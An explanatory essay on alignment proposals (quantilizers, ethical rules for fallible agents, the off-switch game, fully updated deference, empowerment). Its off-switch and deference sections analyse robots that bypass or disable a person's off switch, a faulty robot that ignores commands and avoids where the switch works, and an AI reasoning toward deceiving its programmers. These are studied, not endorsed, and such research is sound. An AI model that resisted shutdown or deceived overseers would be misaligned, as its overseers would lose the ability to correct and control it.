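Jessica Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, does not require the engineer to know how the errors behave. As described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution $\gamma$ of ordinary acts, such as acts weighted by how likely a person is to perform them. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=0.1$, it might generate 1,000 plans that human miners would plausibly make and pick at random from the 100 with the highest expected utility.

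Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm that act $a$ does and that the robot's goal overlooks. Nobody needs to know what $c$ is. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each act in it by at most $1/q$, and all the other acts get probability zero. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer picks $a$, then

$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

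For $q=0.1$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of an ordinary plan. Suppose 1% of ordinary plans do harm of 100 and the rest do none, so the expected harm of an ordinary plan is 1. In the worst case, all the harmful plans are at the top of the robot's ranking. A maximizer then always picks a harmful plan, for an expected harm of 100, while the quantilizer picks one 10% of the time, for an expected harm of 10. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

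This makes quantilizers a natural answer to extremal Goodhart, since they avoid acts that no ordinary agent would consider. They also answer the objection that an agent aiming only for a good enough result might achieve it by building a maximizer. If ordinary miners build a maximizer once in a billion plans, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100 million.

The bound does not ensure safety if ordinary behavior is already dangerous. If one mining plan in 1,000 floods a town, the quantilizer may flood it once in 100, and a rule against flooding towns would protect the residents better. The bound also doesn't help when good plans are very rare. If only one ordinary plan in a million would find any diamonds, the robot needs a $q$ of about a millionth to find them reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the ordinary harm. The choice of $\gamma$ also matters a great deal, because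 plans that are ordinary for a miner with a shovel may not be safe for a robot with explosives. Training a quantilizer at all is another open problem, according to a comment in a discussion at Forethought.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee most. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, each fairly ordinary, and a human miner would take all ten by chance once in a trillion tries. A robot that quantilizes each step separately with $q=0.1$ can make each step 10 times as likely and the whole sequence $10^{10}$ times as likely, which raises the chance of disaster to as much as 1 in 100. The engineer could limit the increase to a factor of 10 by having the robot quantilize over whole plans instead, but then she needs a distribution of ordinary plans that covers everything the robot will do until she next checks on it.

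## Why unreliable judgment favors ethical rules

A quantilizer limits harm by choosing among plans that ordinary people might make. People mostly limit harm with rules, such as those against lying, stealing and killing. Such a rule is a constraint, which excludes an act even when the agent's own calculation favors it. An agent with unreliable judgment may serve its own goals better by following the rule, although this seems to conflict with expected utility theory. One argument for this is based on bias in the agent's judgment, and another on how other people respond to its actions.

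### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky gave the argument from bias in two essays in 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that people evolved to seek power while sincerely believing they would use it for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. A revolutionary may honestly think he is better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace, and still become corrupt once in power. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a person's feeling that she ought to seize power for the good of her tribe is weak evidence that the tribe would benefit.

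The argument has three premises:

1. When the agent judges that a harmful act is for the best, it is wrong more often than it expects.
2. The loss when it is wrong is large compared with the gain when it is right.
3. Thinking longer about the particular case doesn't reliably correct the error.

Therefore, the agent does better by its own goals if it follows a rule against such acts than if it judges each one separately.

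Suppose a harmful act gains 10 if the agent is right about it and loses 20 if the agent is wrong. An agent that feels 95% sure values the act at

$$0.95\times 10-0.05\times 20=8.5$$

But suppose that when it has felt this sure about such acts before, it has been right only 60% of the time. The act is then worth

$$0.6\times 10-0.4\times 20=-2$$

and the agent should hold back. With these stakes, it should act only if it is right more than two thirds of the time.

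Yudkowsky offers little evidence for the evolutionary story, but the calculation depends only on how often the agent is wrong, not on why. An agent with no selfish bias would still face the optimizer's curse if it searched through many harmful plans for the one that looked most justified. The direction of the error does matter. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that overestimate the harm they do to others and would suffocate for fear of using someone else's oxygen. They would need the opposite rule, that the ends do not prohibit the means.

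His essay *Ethical Injunctions* adds that some kinds of act are "black-swan bets", which usually go well but occasionally end in a disaster that the agent's model left out. Suppose a certain kind of lie gains 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 200 in the other. Each lie loses about 1 on average, yet someone who has told 50 of them has a 60% chance of never having seen the disaster, in which case her own record would suggest that such lies are beneficial. She would need the experience of many people to learn otherwise, and a traditional rule may preserve that experience. Yudkowsky thinks deceiving oneself is the worst bet of this kind, because a person who doesn't know the truth can't estimate how much harm her false belief will do.

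### Redoing the calculation

An agent that knows about its bias could apparently replace 95% with 60% and go on calculating, which gives the right answer in the example above without any rule. Yudkowsky replies that reasoning about one's own bias may be biased too. For example, someone who wants to rob a bank for charity probably also wants to believe that she has already allowed for her bias.

Suppose the agent meets 100 cases in which a harmful act seems justified, and the act really is justified in 60 of them. The agent then reconsiders each case. Because most of its original bias remains, it approves 90% of the justified acts but also 80% of the unjustified ones.

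| Policy | Justified acts performed | Unjustified acts performed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act whenever it feels sure | 60 | 40 | −200 |
| Act only if the second look agrees | 54 | 32 | −100 |
| Follow the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act only if a perfect reviewer agrees | 60 | 0 | 600 |

The second look helps, but the agent would still do better to follow the rule. A reviewer that approved the same 54 justified acts would reverse this result if it rejected more than 13 of the 40 unjustified ones. An outsider with nothing to gain might manage that, so the argument may sometimes support requiring someone else's approval instead of a complete ban.

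The argument doesn't support absolute rules either. If the act gained 1,000 when the agent was right, it would be worth 592 even at 60% reliability. But a biased agent may exaggerate the gain as well as its chance of being right. Yudkowsky discusses the saboteurs who sank a Norwegian ferry in the Second World War to destroy heavy water meant for Germany's nuclear program. The ferry's watchman had found them on board and let them stay because he believed they were escaping the Gestapo. They didn't warn him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky says he "can't say a word against it", although he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway. He also doubts he can endorse rules that bind people regardless of what they know.

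He does not extend the argument to every kind of mind. He thinks that in a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates and had no tendency to be corrupted by power, it would be right to kill one innocent person to save five. He suggests that an AI whose goals are still under construction should shut down automatically, without recalculating, if it ever concludes that it ought to deceive its programmers, because that conclusion probably means something has gone wrong with its goals. He admits that he doesn't know how to build such a system.

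A biased person who breaks a good rule usually fails by her own standards, but an AI with the wrong goal may not. The glass-counting robot may correctly judge that deceiving its engineer would bring in more stones, so the argument from bias gives it no reason to accept a rule against deception, though it does give the engineer a reason to install one. The robot would have its own reason only if its goal allowed for the possibility that the engineer had specified that goal wrongly.

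Rules also have to refer to things in the world. A rule against harming people won't protect everyone from a robot whose variable "person" leaves out people in dark clothing. An agent with an inaccurate model of the world therefore needs rules it can apply correctly using that model.

### Where plans don't collide

An agent could be well calibrated about rocks and machines and still get bad results among people, who change their plans in response to what it does. Anna Salamon (2025), in *Ethical Design Patterns*, compares ethical norms to the standard patterns that programmers use to keep large software understandable. Without them, she argues, an attempt to do good on a large scale is as likely to get tangled as a program written without any structure. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

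1. Many acts have unpredictable effects because they obstruct other people's plans, and those people respond.
2. Effects are most predictable where people can pursue what they want without obstructing one another.
3. Norms such as honesty and respect for property create such areas, and people who break the norms damage them.

Therefore, an agent that wants predictably good effects has reason to follow these norms and help maintain them.

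Salamon's examples of acts that often backfire include political assassinations, price controls and pressuring a relative to change her mind. By contrast, Salamon can count on having tea if she buys some, and people can usually share facts, make friends, organize a volunteer fire department or, where the rule of law works well, start a business.

Suppose a plan works only if none of 20 people interferes with it, and each leaves it alone with probability 0.95. It succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If property norms reduce the number of people it depends on to two, its chance of success rises to about 90%.

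Institutions need similar norms to stick to their purpose. Salamon imagines an official who wants a postal service that will deliver mail well for decades. The official gives it a simple purpose that everyone can recognize as valuable, links promotion to good work, protects whistleblowers and lets many people check the delivery records. A postal worker who wants a raise then has a reason to deliver the mail, and managers find it harder to hide failures. Salamon expects that without such norms, staff would build up their own power at the expense of the service.

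These examples make the argument plausible, but they don't compare cases systematically. Buying tea is a much smaller undertaking than controlling prices, so its effects might be easier to predict under any norms. Property can also obstruct people. A prospector who fences off a hillside makes her plans more secure, but a herder may lose his path to water. Laws that treated human beings as property made slaveholders' plans more predictable. The argument supports norms that let everyone affected pursue their plans, which existing norms may not do.

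### What other people know about their own interests

Besides not knowing how people will respond, the agent may not know what would be good for them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so when society interferes in something that concerns only her, it is likely to do so wrongly. Mill made some exceptions, including for children. He also thought a passerby could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man presumably didn't want to fall into the river.

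Friedrich Hayek made a related point about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machines are idle this week, and no planner could collect it all in time. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce and its price rises. Buyers then use less tin, although most of them don't know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

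Both points give an agent a reason to respect other people's choices when it understands their interests poorly. Property lets people act on what only they know, while prices and honest statements pass some of that knowledge to others. If the agent lies to people, they act on its poor understanding of their interests instead of their own knowledge.

But people can be wrong about their interests, as addicts often are. Mill's argument depends on people knowing their own interests better than outsiders do, so it fails wherever an outsider knows better. Prices also don't reflect the interests of people who have no money, or harms to third parties. If a mine poisons a river, the price of its diamonds may not include the damage.

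### A bad meal at a vegan restaurant

Jeff Kaufman gives a small example of how calculation goes wrong in *Commonsense Good, Creative Good* (2023). A vegan eats a bad meal at a vegan restaurant and considers leaving a false five-star review, because an honest one might send customers to restaurants that serve meat. Kaufman describes three ways in which the false review could harm animals:

- People who eat meat try the restaurant and conclude that even the best vegan food is terrible.
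- Good vegan restaurants can no longer stand out, so they have less reason to improve.
- People notice that vegans lie about food and stop trusting what they say about health.

Kaufman doesn't claim to know that these effects would outweigh the extra customers. He argues that someone who begins this kind of calculation can easily reach a surprising conclusion that she would have reversed with a little more thought. He recommends ordinary virtues such as honesty and kindness for daily life, and careful calculation for the few decisions that matter most, such as choosing a career or deciding where to donate. He thinks a donation that helps 1,000 people is clearly ten times better than one that helps 100, though common sense approves of both equally.

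Kaufman's important decisions are mostly between acts that ordinary ethics already permits, so his view need not conflict with Yudkowsky's worry about people who break rules for some enormous benefit. An agent can use rules to exclude lying and theft, then calculate which of the remaining acts does the most good.

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives further reasons not to calculate every decision. An agent may not know all its options, their possible consequences, or how valuable and probable those consequences are, and finding out can take more effort than it is worth. Hooker imagines spending months choosing between two cheap bicycles while losing 45 minutes every working day by walking.

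People also need assurance about what others will do. Suppose a lender gains 1 if a borrower keeps a promise to repay and loses 10 if he breaks it. If he repays 99% of the time, the loan is worth 0.89 to her. If she knows that he recalculates each time whether to repay, and does so in only seven cases out of eight, the loan is worth −0.375 and she refuses. The borrower then loses the benefit of every loan, including the ones he would have repaid. This would happen even if he broke his promises only when that was for the best.

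### Cluelessness

These arguments compare the consequences of following rules with the consequences of calculating. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that people know almost nothing about the consequences of their acts. Greaves illustrates the problem in *Cluelessness* (2016) with someone who stops to help an old woman cross the road. This causes a few seconds' delay for both of them and for many people they later pass. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay changes which child they conceive. Everything the child goes on to do is then partly a consequence of helping the woman.

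The distant effects probably won't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, which could easily be larger than the benefit of helping someone across a road. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout reconstructs Lenman's argument in stark form: if consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, were true, it would be nearly impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust; he obviously did, so consequentialism must be false.

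Greaves replies that the agent can still compare expected values. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The agent should give both stories the same probability, so they don't affect the difference in expected value between the two acts. This step relies on the principle that symmetrical evidence calls for equal probabilities. Lenman rejects the principle because unrestricted versions of it lead to contradictions. Greaves answers that statistical reasoning in medicine relies on a similar principle.

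Greaves thinks a harder problem remains when the evidence isn't symmetrical. Giving people bednets saves children from malaria, but it may also affect the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Suppose the direct benefit is 10, the later effects are either +100 or −100, and the agent can say only that the probability of +100 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected value is then anywhere from −10 to 30. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), Yim argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

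Cluelessness doesn't automatically favor rules, because the effects of honesty over the next thousand years are as hard to estimate as the effects of a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* suggests that predicting what happens if everyone repeatedly follows a procedure may sometimes be easier than predicting what happens if one person follows it once, but adds that the size of this advantage is hard to tell. Experience can show which rules work over years or decades. The agent that was right 60% of the time also had to judge its record by results it could observe. Both arguments are therefore much stronger for effects that people live to see than for effects on the distant future.

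### Whether good rules turn back into calculation

Hooker distinguishes between using rules to make decisions and using them to define what is right. According to him, nearly all consequentialists accept that people should make most decisions by following familiar rules. Act consequentialists still say that an act is right only if no alternative has better consequences. Rule consequentialists say that an act is right if the rules with the best consequences permit it. George Berkeley expressed a similar idea in 1712, writing that the rule aims at the good of mankind, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*).

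Critics object that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. If lying would do more good in some case, the rule "never lie, except in cases like this one" would apparently have better consequences than "never lie." The same argument applies to every other such case. Once the rule contains all of these exceptions, it permits exactly the acts with the best consequences, and it no longer constrains anyone who calculates correctly.

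The usual reply is that a rule's consequences depend on how people would actually apply it. In the earlier table, adding an exception for justified harmful acts would gain 600 if agents always recognized those acts, but lose 100 if they relied on the second look. A long list of exceptions is also hard to teach and makes it harder for people to trust one another. So the best rule for fallible agents can differ from act consequentialism, but the difference shrinks as they become more reliable.

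Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, discusses a dilemma in which rule-consequentialism either collapses or is inconsistent. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* explains that the charge of inconsistency arises because the rules will sometimes require an act that does less good than an alternative. If the good is what ultimately matters, it seems strange to follow a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good.

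Yudkowsky largely avoids this dilemma because he doesn't use rules to define what is right. He calls his position consequentialism "one meta-level up", meaning that people should follow the rules because trying to calculate exceptions has bad consequences. But he has to accept that an agent following a good policy may sometimes do less good than it could have.

### Semmelweis and the norms of Vienna

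Existing norms can also stop people from accepting a true and urgent claim. Salamon discusses Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked at a hospital in Vienna in the 1840s where about 7% of women died after giving birth. He had strong evidence that far fewer would die if doctors washed their hands in chlorinated lime. The hospital didn't adopt the practice and dismissed him. He became more agitated as people ignored him and was eventually committed to an asylum, where he died two weeks later, probably from a beating. Gustav Michaelis, one of the few doctors who believed him, killed himself out of guilt over the patients he had probably infected.

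The claim would have been easy to test. If a ward delivered 300 babies a month and handwashing cut the death rate from 7% to 2%, the expected number of deaths per month would fall from 21 to 6. If handwashing did nothing, six or fewer deaths would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 5,000.

Salamon relies on Wikipedia for the history and calls herself fairly uninformed about it. She puts part of the blame on the lack of a germ theory and part on a gap in ethics. People had no acceptable way to say that respected doctors had killed their patients by being unclean. Many may have avoided looking closely at the evidence because they would then have had to condemn their friends.

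Semmelweis's case counts against following every established norm, but not against the argument from bias. He had counts of deaths to support his confidence, and he was asking doctors to wash their hands, not to harm anyone. The norms that hindered him protected reputations. The case is more troubling for Salamon's argument, because respect for doctors presumably also helped the hospital run smoothly. She answers that people can create new norms to settle conflicts between old ones. Jewish law, for example, allows people to break the Sabbath to save a life. In Vienna, a norm that protected doctors who admitted past mistakes might have made Semmelweis's claim easier to accept.

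Salamon thinks public debate about AI has a similar gap. She favors the principle that companies probably shouldn't build something that most experts think has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. Others fear that governments would use this principle to seize control of technology. She argues that overriding their concern would create opponents, attract allies who want power for its own sake, and make it harder for the principle's supporters to notice the danger themselves. But finding a norm that satisfies both sides takes time, and people can die during the delay, as women did in Vienna while doctors protected their reputations.

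### Respect from an agent with a perfect map

A Kantian would say that both arguments give the wrong reason for respecting people. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. On this view, a lie wrongs a person by using her as a tool, even if the liar can predict every consequence.

Suppose a doctor can predict the future perfectly. He knows that a patient will refuse a treatment if he tells her the truth, but that if he lies, she will accept it, recover fully and never find out. The argument from bias doesn't apply because his judgment is never wrong, and the lie can't backfire because he has predicted how everyone will respond. A Kantian will still object that the decision was hers. Correctly predicting that she would later forgive him is not the same as asking for her consent.

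A consequentialist can partly account for this. The patient may want not to be deceived even if she never finds out, like the woman who wanted her name on the plaque in space. A doctor who cares about what his patients want will count the lie as a harm. But a large enough medical benefit would outweigh that harm, whereas Kant held that some duties allow no exceptions. Many philosophers who reject his absolutism still hold that a person shouldn't tell one lie to prevent several others.

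The disagreement matters more as agents become more reliable. If the agent in the first example improves from 60% to 90% reliability, the harmful act has an expected value of $0.9\times 10-0.1\times 20=7$, and the argument from bias no longer supports the rule. On the Kantian view, better predictions don't weaken the reason for respect. People may seldom notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal for an agent that expected its judgment to become much better than ours.

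Kantians still need a model of the world to apply their constraints, because an agent can be unsure whether an act would violate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two skiers, each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop them only by shooting them. Under his moral theory, he should shoot deliberate killers but must not shoot innocent people, and he can't be sure which each skier is. Suppose he thinks each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the most risk he may take of killing an innocent person is 10%. He may shoot either one alone, but the chance that at least one is innocent is $1-0.94^2$, or about 11.6%, so he must not shoot both. If he judges each shot separately, he may shoot both with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through both, although the risk is the same.

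## Acting well toward people whose interests cannot be predicted

A constraint such as the marksman's specifies whom an agent must not harm, but not how a robot should help a person when it doesn't know what she wants. Mill and Hayek gave reasons to leave many such decisions to the people they concern, and Salamon argued for norms that keep people from obstructing one another. AI researchers have developed similar mathematical proposals. In some, the robot lets the person decide, and in others it protects her ability to get whatever she turns out to want.

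### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot wants what is best for her but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options: take the action at once, bypassing her off switch; propose it and wait; or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

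Suppose the act would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. She knows which, but the robot doesn't. Acting at once is worth

$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 20=7$$

If the robot waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the act when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth $0.9\times 10=9$. Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. She allows a good act with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

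$$0.9\times 10\,(1-e)-0.1\times 20\,e=9-11e$$

This is more than 7 as long as $e$ is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

In general, let $U$ be the act's value to her and $\pi(U)$ the probability that she allows it. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{E[U],0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always chooses correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive when the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free evidence, because the robot learns from her decision whether the act is good. If lightning pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no such reason to leave the switch connected.

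A robot that is certain of her preferences has nothing to learn from her. If it is sure that the act is worth 10, waiting is worth $10(1-e)$, so any chance $e$ that she mistakenly stops it is a reason not to wait. This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For example, she might block the good act 12% of the time but allow the bad one only 2%. Waiting is then worth about 7.9, so the robot should still wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

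A designer could get the robot to wait more often by making it less sure of everything, but the robot would then be worse at choosing what to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the robot has many acts to choose from.

### When the robot knows something she doesn't

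The game assumes the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has found is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

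| Her system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees, and always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average. The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which yields $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$. So an AI can have a reason to bypass the person it is helping even when its goal is exactly right and she never makes a mistake.

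If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that with partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, the AI sometimes waits less often under the best policy.

### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of her orders. If she sometimes gives bad orders, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys. But this result assumes that the robot's model includes everything she cares about.

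Suppose the engineer can order the robot to dig for 0, 5 or 10 diamonds. She orders 5 because digging for 10 would poison the river, but the robot's model of her contains nothing about rivers. In that model, 10 is best if she likes diamonds and 0 is best if she dislikes them, so 5 is never the best order. The robot therefore concludes that she made a mistake and never follows the order.

In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model was missing some features of the person's preferences obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model contained irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore suggest that designers include too many features rather than too few. The robot can also obey for a trial period, checking whether each order makes sense under its model. If many don't,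 the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. This check helped in the simulations, but it can only detect missing features that affect the trial orders, so a robot whose model omits the river would pass if none of those orders involved it.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can remove all of a robot's incentive to obey. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 to a person and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky act's value and can tell the robot what to do. But in 10% of cases, the robot's formula for her preferences has a sign error, so it calculates that the risky act is worth 2 or 54 and chooses it whatever she says. In half of those cases, or 5% of all cases, she loses 50, which lowers her average outcome by 2.5. The other 95% can raise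 it by at most 1.9, so she would be better off without the robot.

Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot's calculations give it no reason to stop. If the designer instead makes the robot shut down on command regardless of its calculations, the person can order the safe act and switch off any robot that disobeys. The expected value is then $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9$. But if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it will, and the expected loss returns.

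Carey's forced shutdown is the kind of constraint Yudkowsky recommended for an AI whose goals are still being developed. It depends on one small part of the robot working correctly, whereas the incentive in the off-switch game depends on the robot's whole model of what a person might want.

### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose the person in the off-switch game makes mistakes 5% of the time. Waiting for her decision is worth $9-11\times 0.05=8.45$. But the robot expects that if it disabled the switch and studied her for a month, it could judge such acts itself with a 1% error rate, which would be worth 8.89. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch now, while it is still uncertain, so that it can act on what it learns later.

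Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this possibility, since in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. The article *updated deference* treats it as a basic obstacle to using uncertainty about goals to make AI systems accept correction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the article as a reply from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game.

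If the robot's beliefs eventually settle on what the person really wants, little goes wrong when it stops deferring. But someone has to write down the starting beliefs and the rule that connects the person's behavior to her wishes. If that rule leaves out rivers, no amount of evidence will add them, and the robot will expect 8.89 from a policy that is really much worse. The robot will also see attempts to correct the rule as attempts to give it the wrong goal.

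The article considers making the AI believe that it can't learn the true goal by watching people. But the AI defers to people only because it thinks they pursue the true goal fairly well, and if they do, their behavior should reveal it. Once the AI has learned all it can, it will average over the goals it still considers possible and act as if it had a fixed goal. For instance, an AI that can't tell whether the true goal is paperclips or staples might fill half the universe with each, which would score better on average than anything people are likely to do.

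The AI would apparently keep deferring only if it believed that its conclusions would be wrong no matter how much evidence it considered, including this warning. The article compares this to a puzzle in which Death has correctly predicted which of two cities a traveler will flee to. Nobody has turned the comparison into a working design. The argument is strongest for an AI that can learn more about people than they know about themselves. An AI that will never judge a person's interests as well as she does has no reason to take the decision away from her.

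### A helper that guesses

Another approach gives the robot a goal that doesn't mention what the person wants. The small grid below shows why this might help.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Wall | Alcove | Wall | Spring |
| Middle row | Person | Floor | Crate | Floor |
| Bottom row | Wall | Wall | Wall | Workshop |

A person wants to reach either the spring or the workshop, but a crate she can't move blocks the corridor. A robot can carry the crate once. It can drop the crate in the workshop or the spring, which clears her path immediately but makes that place useless to her. Or it can take the crate back to the alcove, which leaves both places open but delays her by three steps. Reaching her goal is worth 10 to her, minus 1 for each step of delay. Based on her past behavior, the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to her wanting the spring.

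| Where the robot puts the crate | Value if she wants the spring | Value if she wants the workshop | Expected value | Places she can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Spring | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Alcove | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

A robot that maximizes expected value puts the crate in the workshop. One time in five, that is exactly where she was going.

Watching her first leaves the robot's probability at 0.8, because her best move is to walk up to the crate whichever place she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an act that is best for either of two goals can't make an observer certain which one the person has, however rational the person is.

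If 0.8 is accurate, guessing does better on average. But guessing beats the alcove only when the robot is right more than 70% of the time. If it is right only 65% of the time when it is 80% sure, guessing is worth 6.5 and the alcove is worth 7. A rule to keep both places open protects her from this overconfidence, but it causes some delay when the robot's guess would have been right.

### Empowerment

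To follow such a rule in more complicated surroundings, the robot needs a measure of how much a person can do. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one that they called empowerment. Let $A$ be the person's act and $S'$ the state that follows. Her empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')=\max_{p(a)}\,[H(S')-H(S'\mid A)]$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, and $I$, the mutual information, is how much an observer learns about what happens next from seeing her act. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her acts. In an elevator with four working buttons, she can select any of four floors, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the buttons do nothing and the elevator goes to a random floor, she can still end up on any floor, but her empowerment is 0. In the grid, her empowerment is 1 bit in the alcove and 0 in either of the other places.

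Empowerment is hard to compute, so *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses simpler measures, such as the number of states another agent can reach within a given number of steps, or the entropy of where it ends up. A helper can estimate these just by watching the other agent. But the random elevator has the same entropy as one with working buttons, so the entropy measure doesn't distinguish between outcomes an agent controls and outcomes that happen by chance.

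In one test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, a "leader" wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while a helper stands on a switch. The helper knows nothing about the apple. They report that helpers trained to widen the leader's choices did about as well as helpers trained to cooperate, and sometimes better. They also found cases where maximizing choice led to poor results. They expected the approach to work because almost any goal is easier to reach with more options, which is also why researchers worry that AI systems will seek power for themselves.

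In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) use "effective empowerment", which measures how much influence a person's acts have as she actually behaves, rather than the most influence they could have. They tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals together, by pairing the assistant with a program that imitates human play. The table gives the average scores.

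| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the goal | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the assistant that tried to work out the cook's goal did much worse than one that moved at random. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowering assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full.

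Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people. They prove a link between effective empowerment and how well people achieve their goals, but the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real people care a lot about a few things and not at all about most others. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same objective to coding assistants, which often begin a suggestion well and then go on to write functions the programmer didn't want.

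### Human power as an objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that refers directly to goals, though not to anyone's actual goals. The robot considers many goals $g$ that a person might have and estimates the probability $V(g)$ that she would achieve each one if she had it. Her power in bits is

$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

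With $\zeta=2$, a person who can secure either of two outcomes has $\log_2(1+1)=1$ bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each leading to two of four outcomes, she has $\log_2(4\times 0.25)=0$ bits. The exponent therefore gives the robot a reason to make her options reliable.

The estimates allow for people's mistakes, so the robot doesn't offer as many options as it can. In one case that Heitzig and Potham analyze, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably a person picks the option she wants. For $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$ this is about 19. Under their model of her mistakes, she would pick the option she wanted from those 19 only about half the time, so 19 seems like too many for most purposes.

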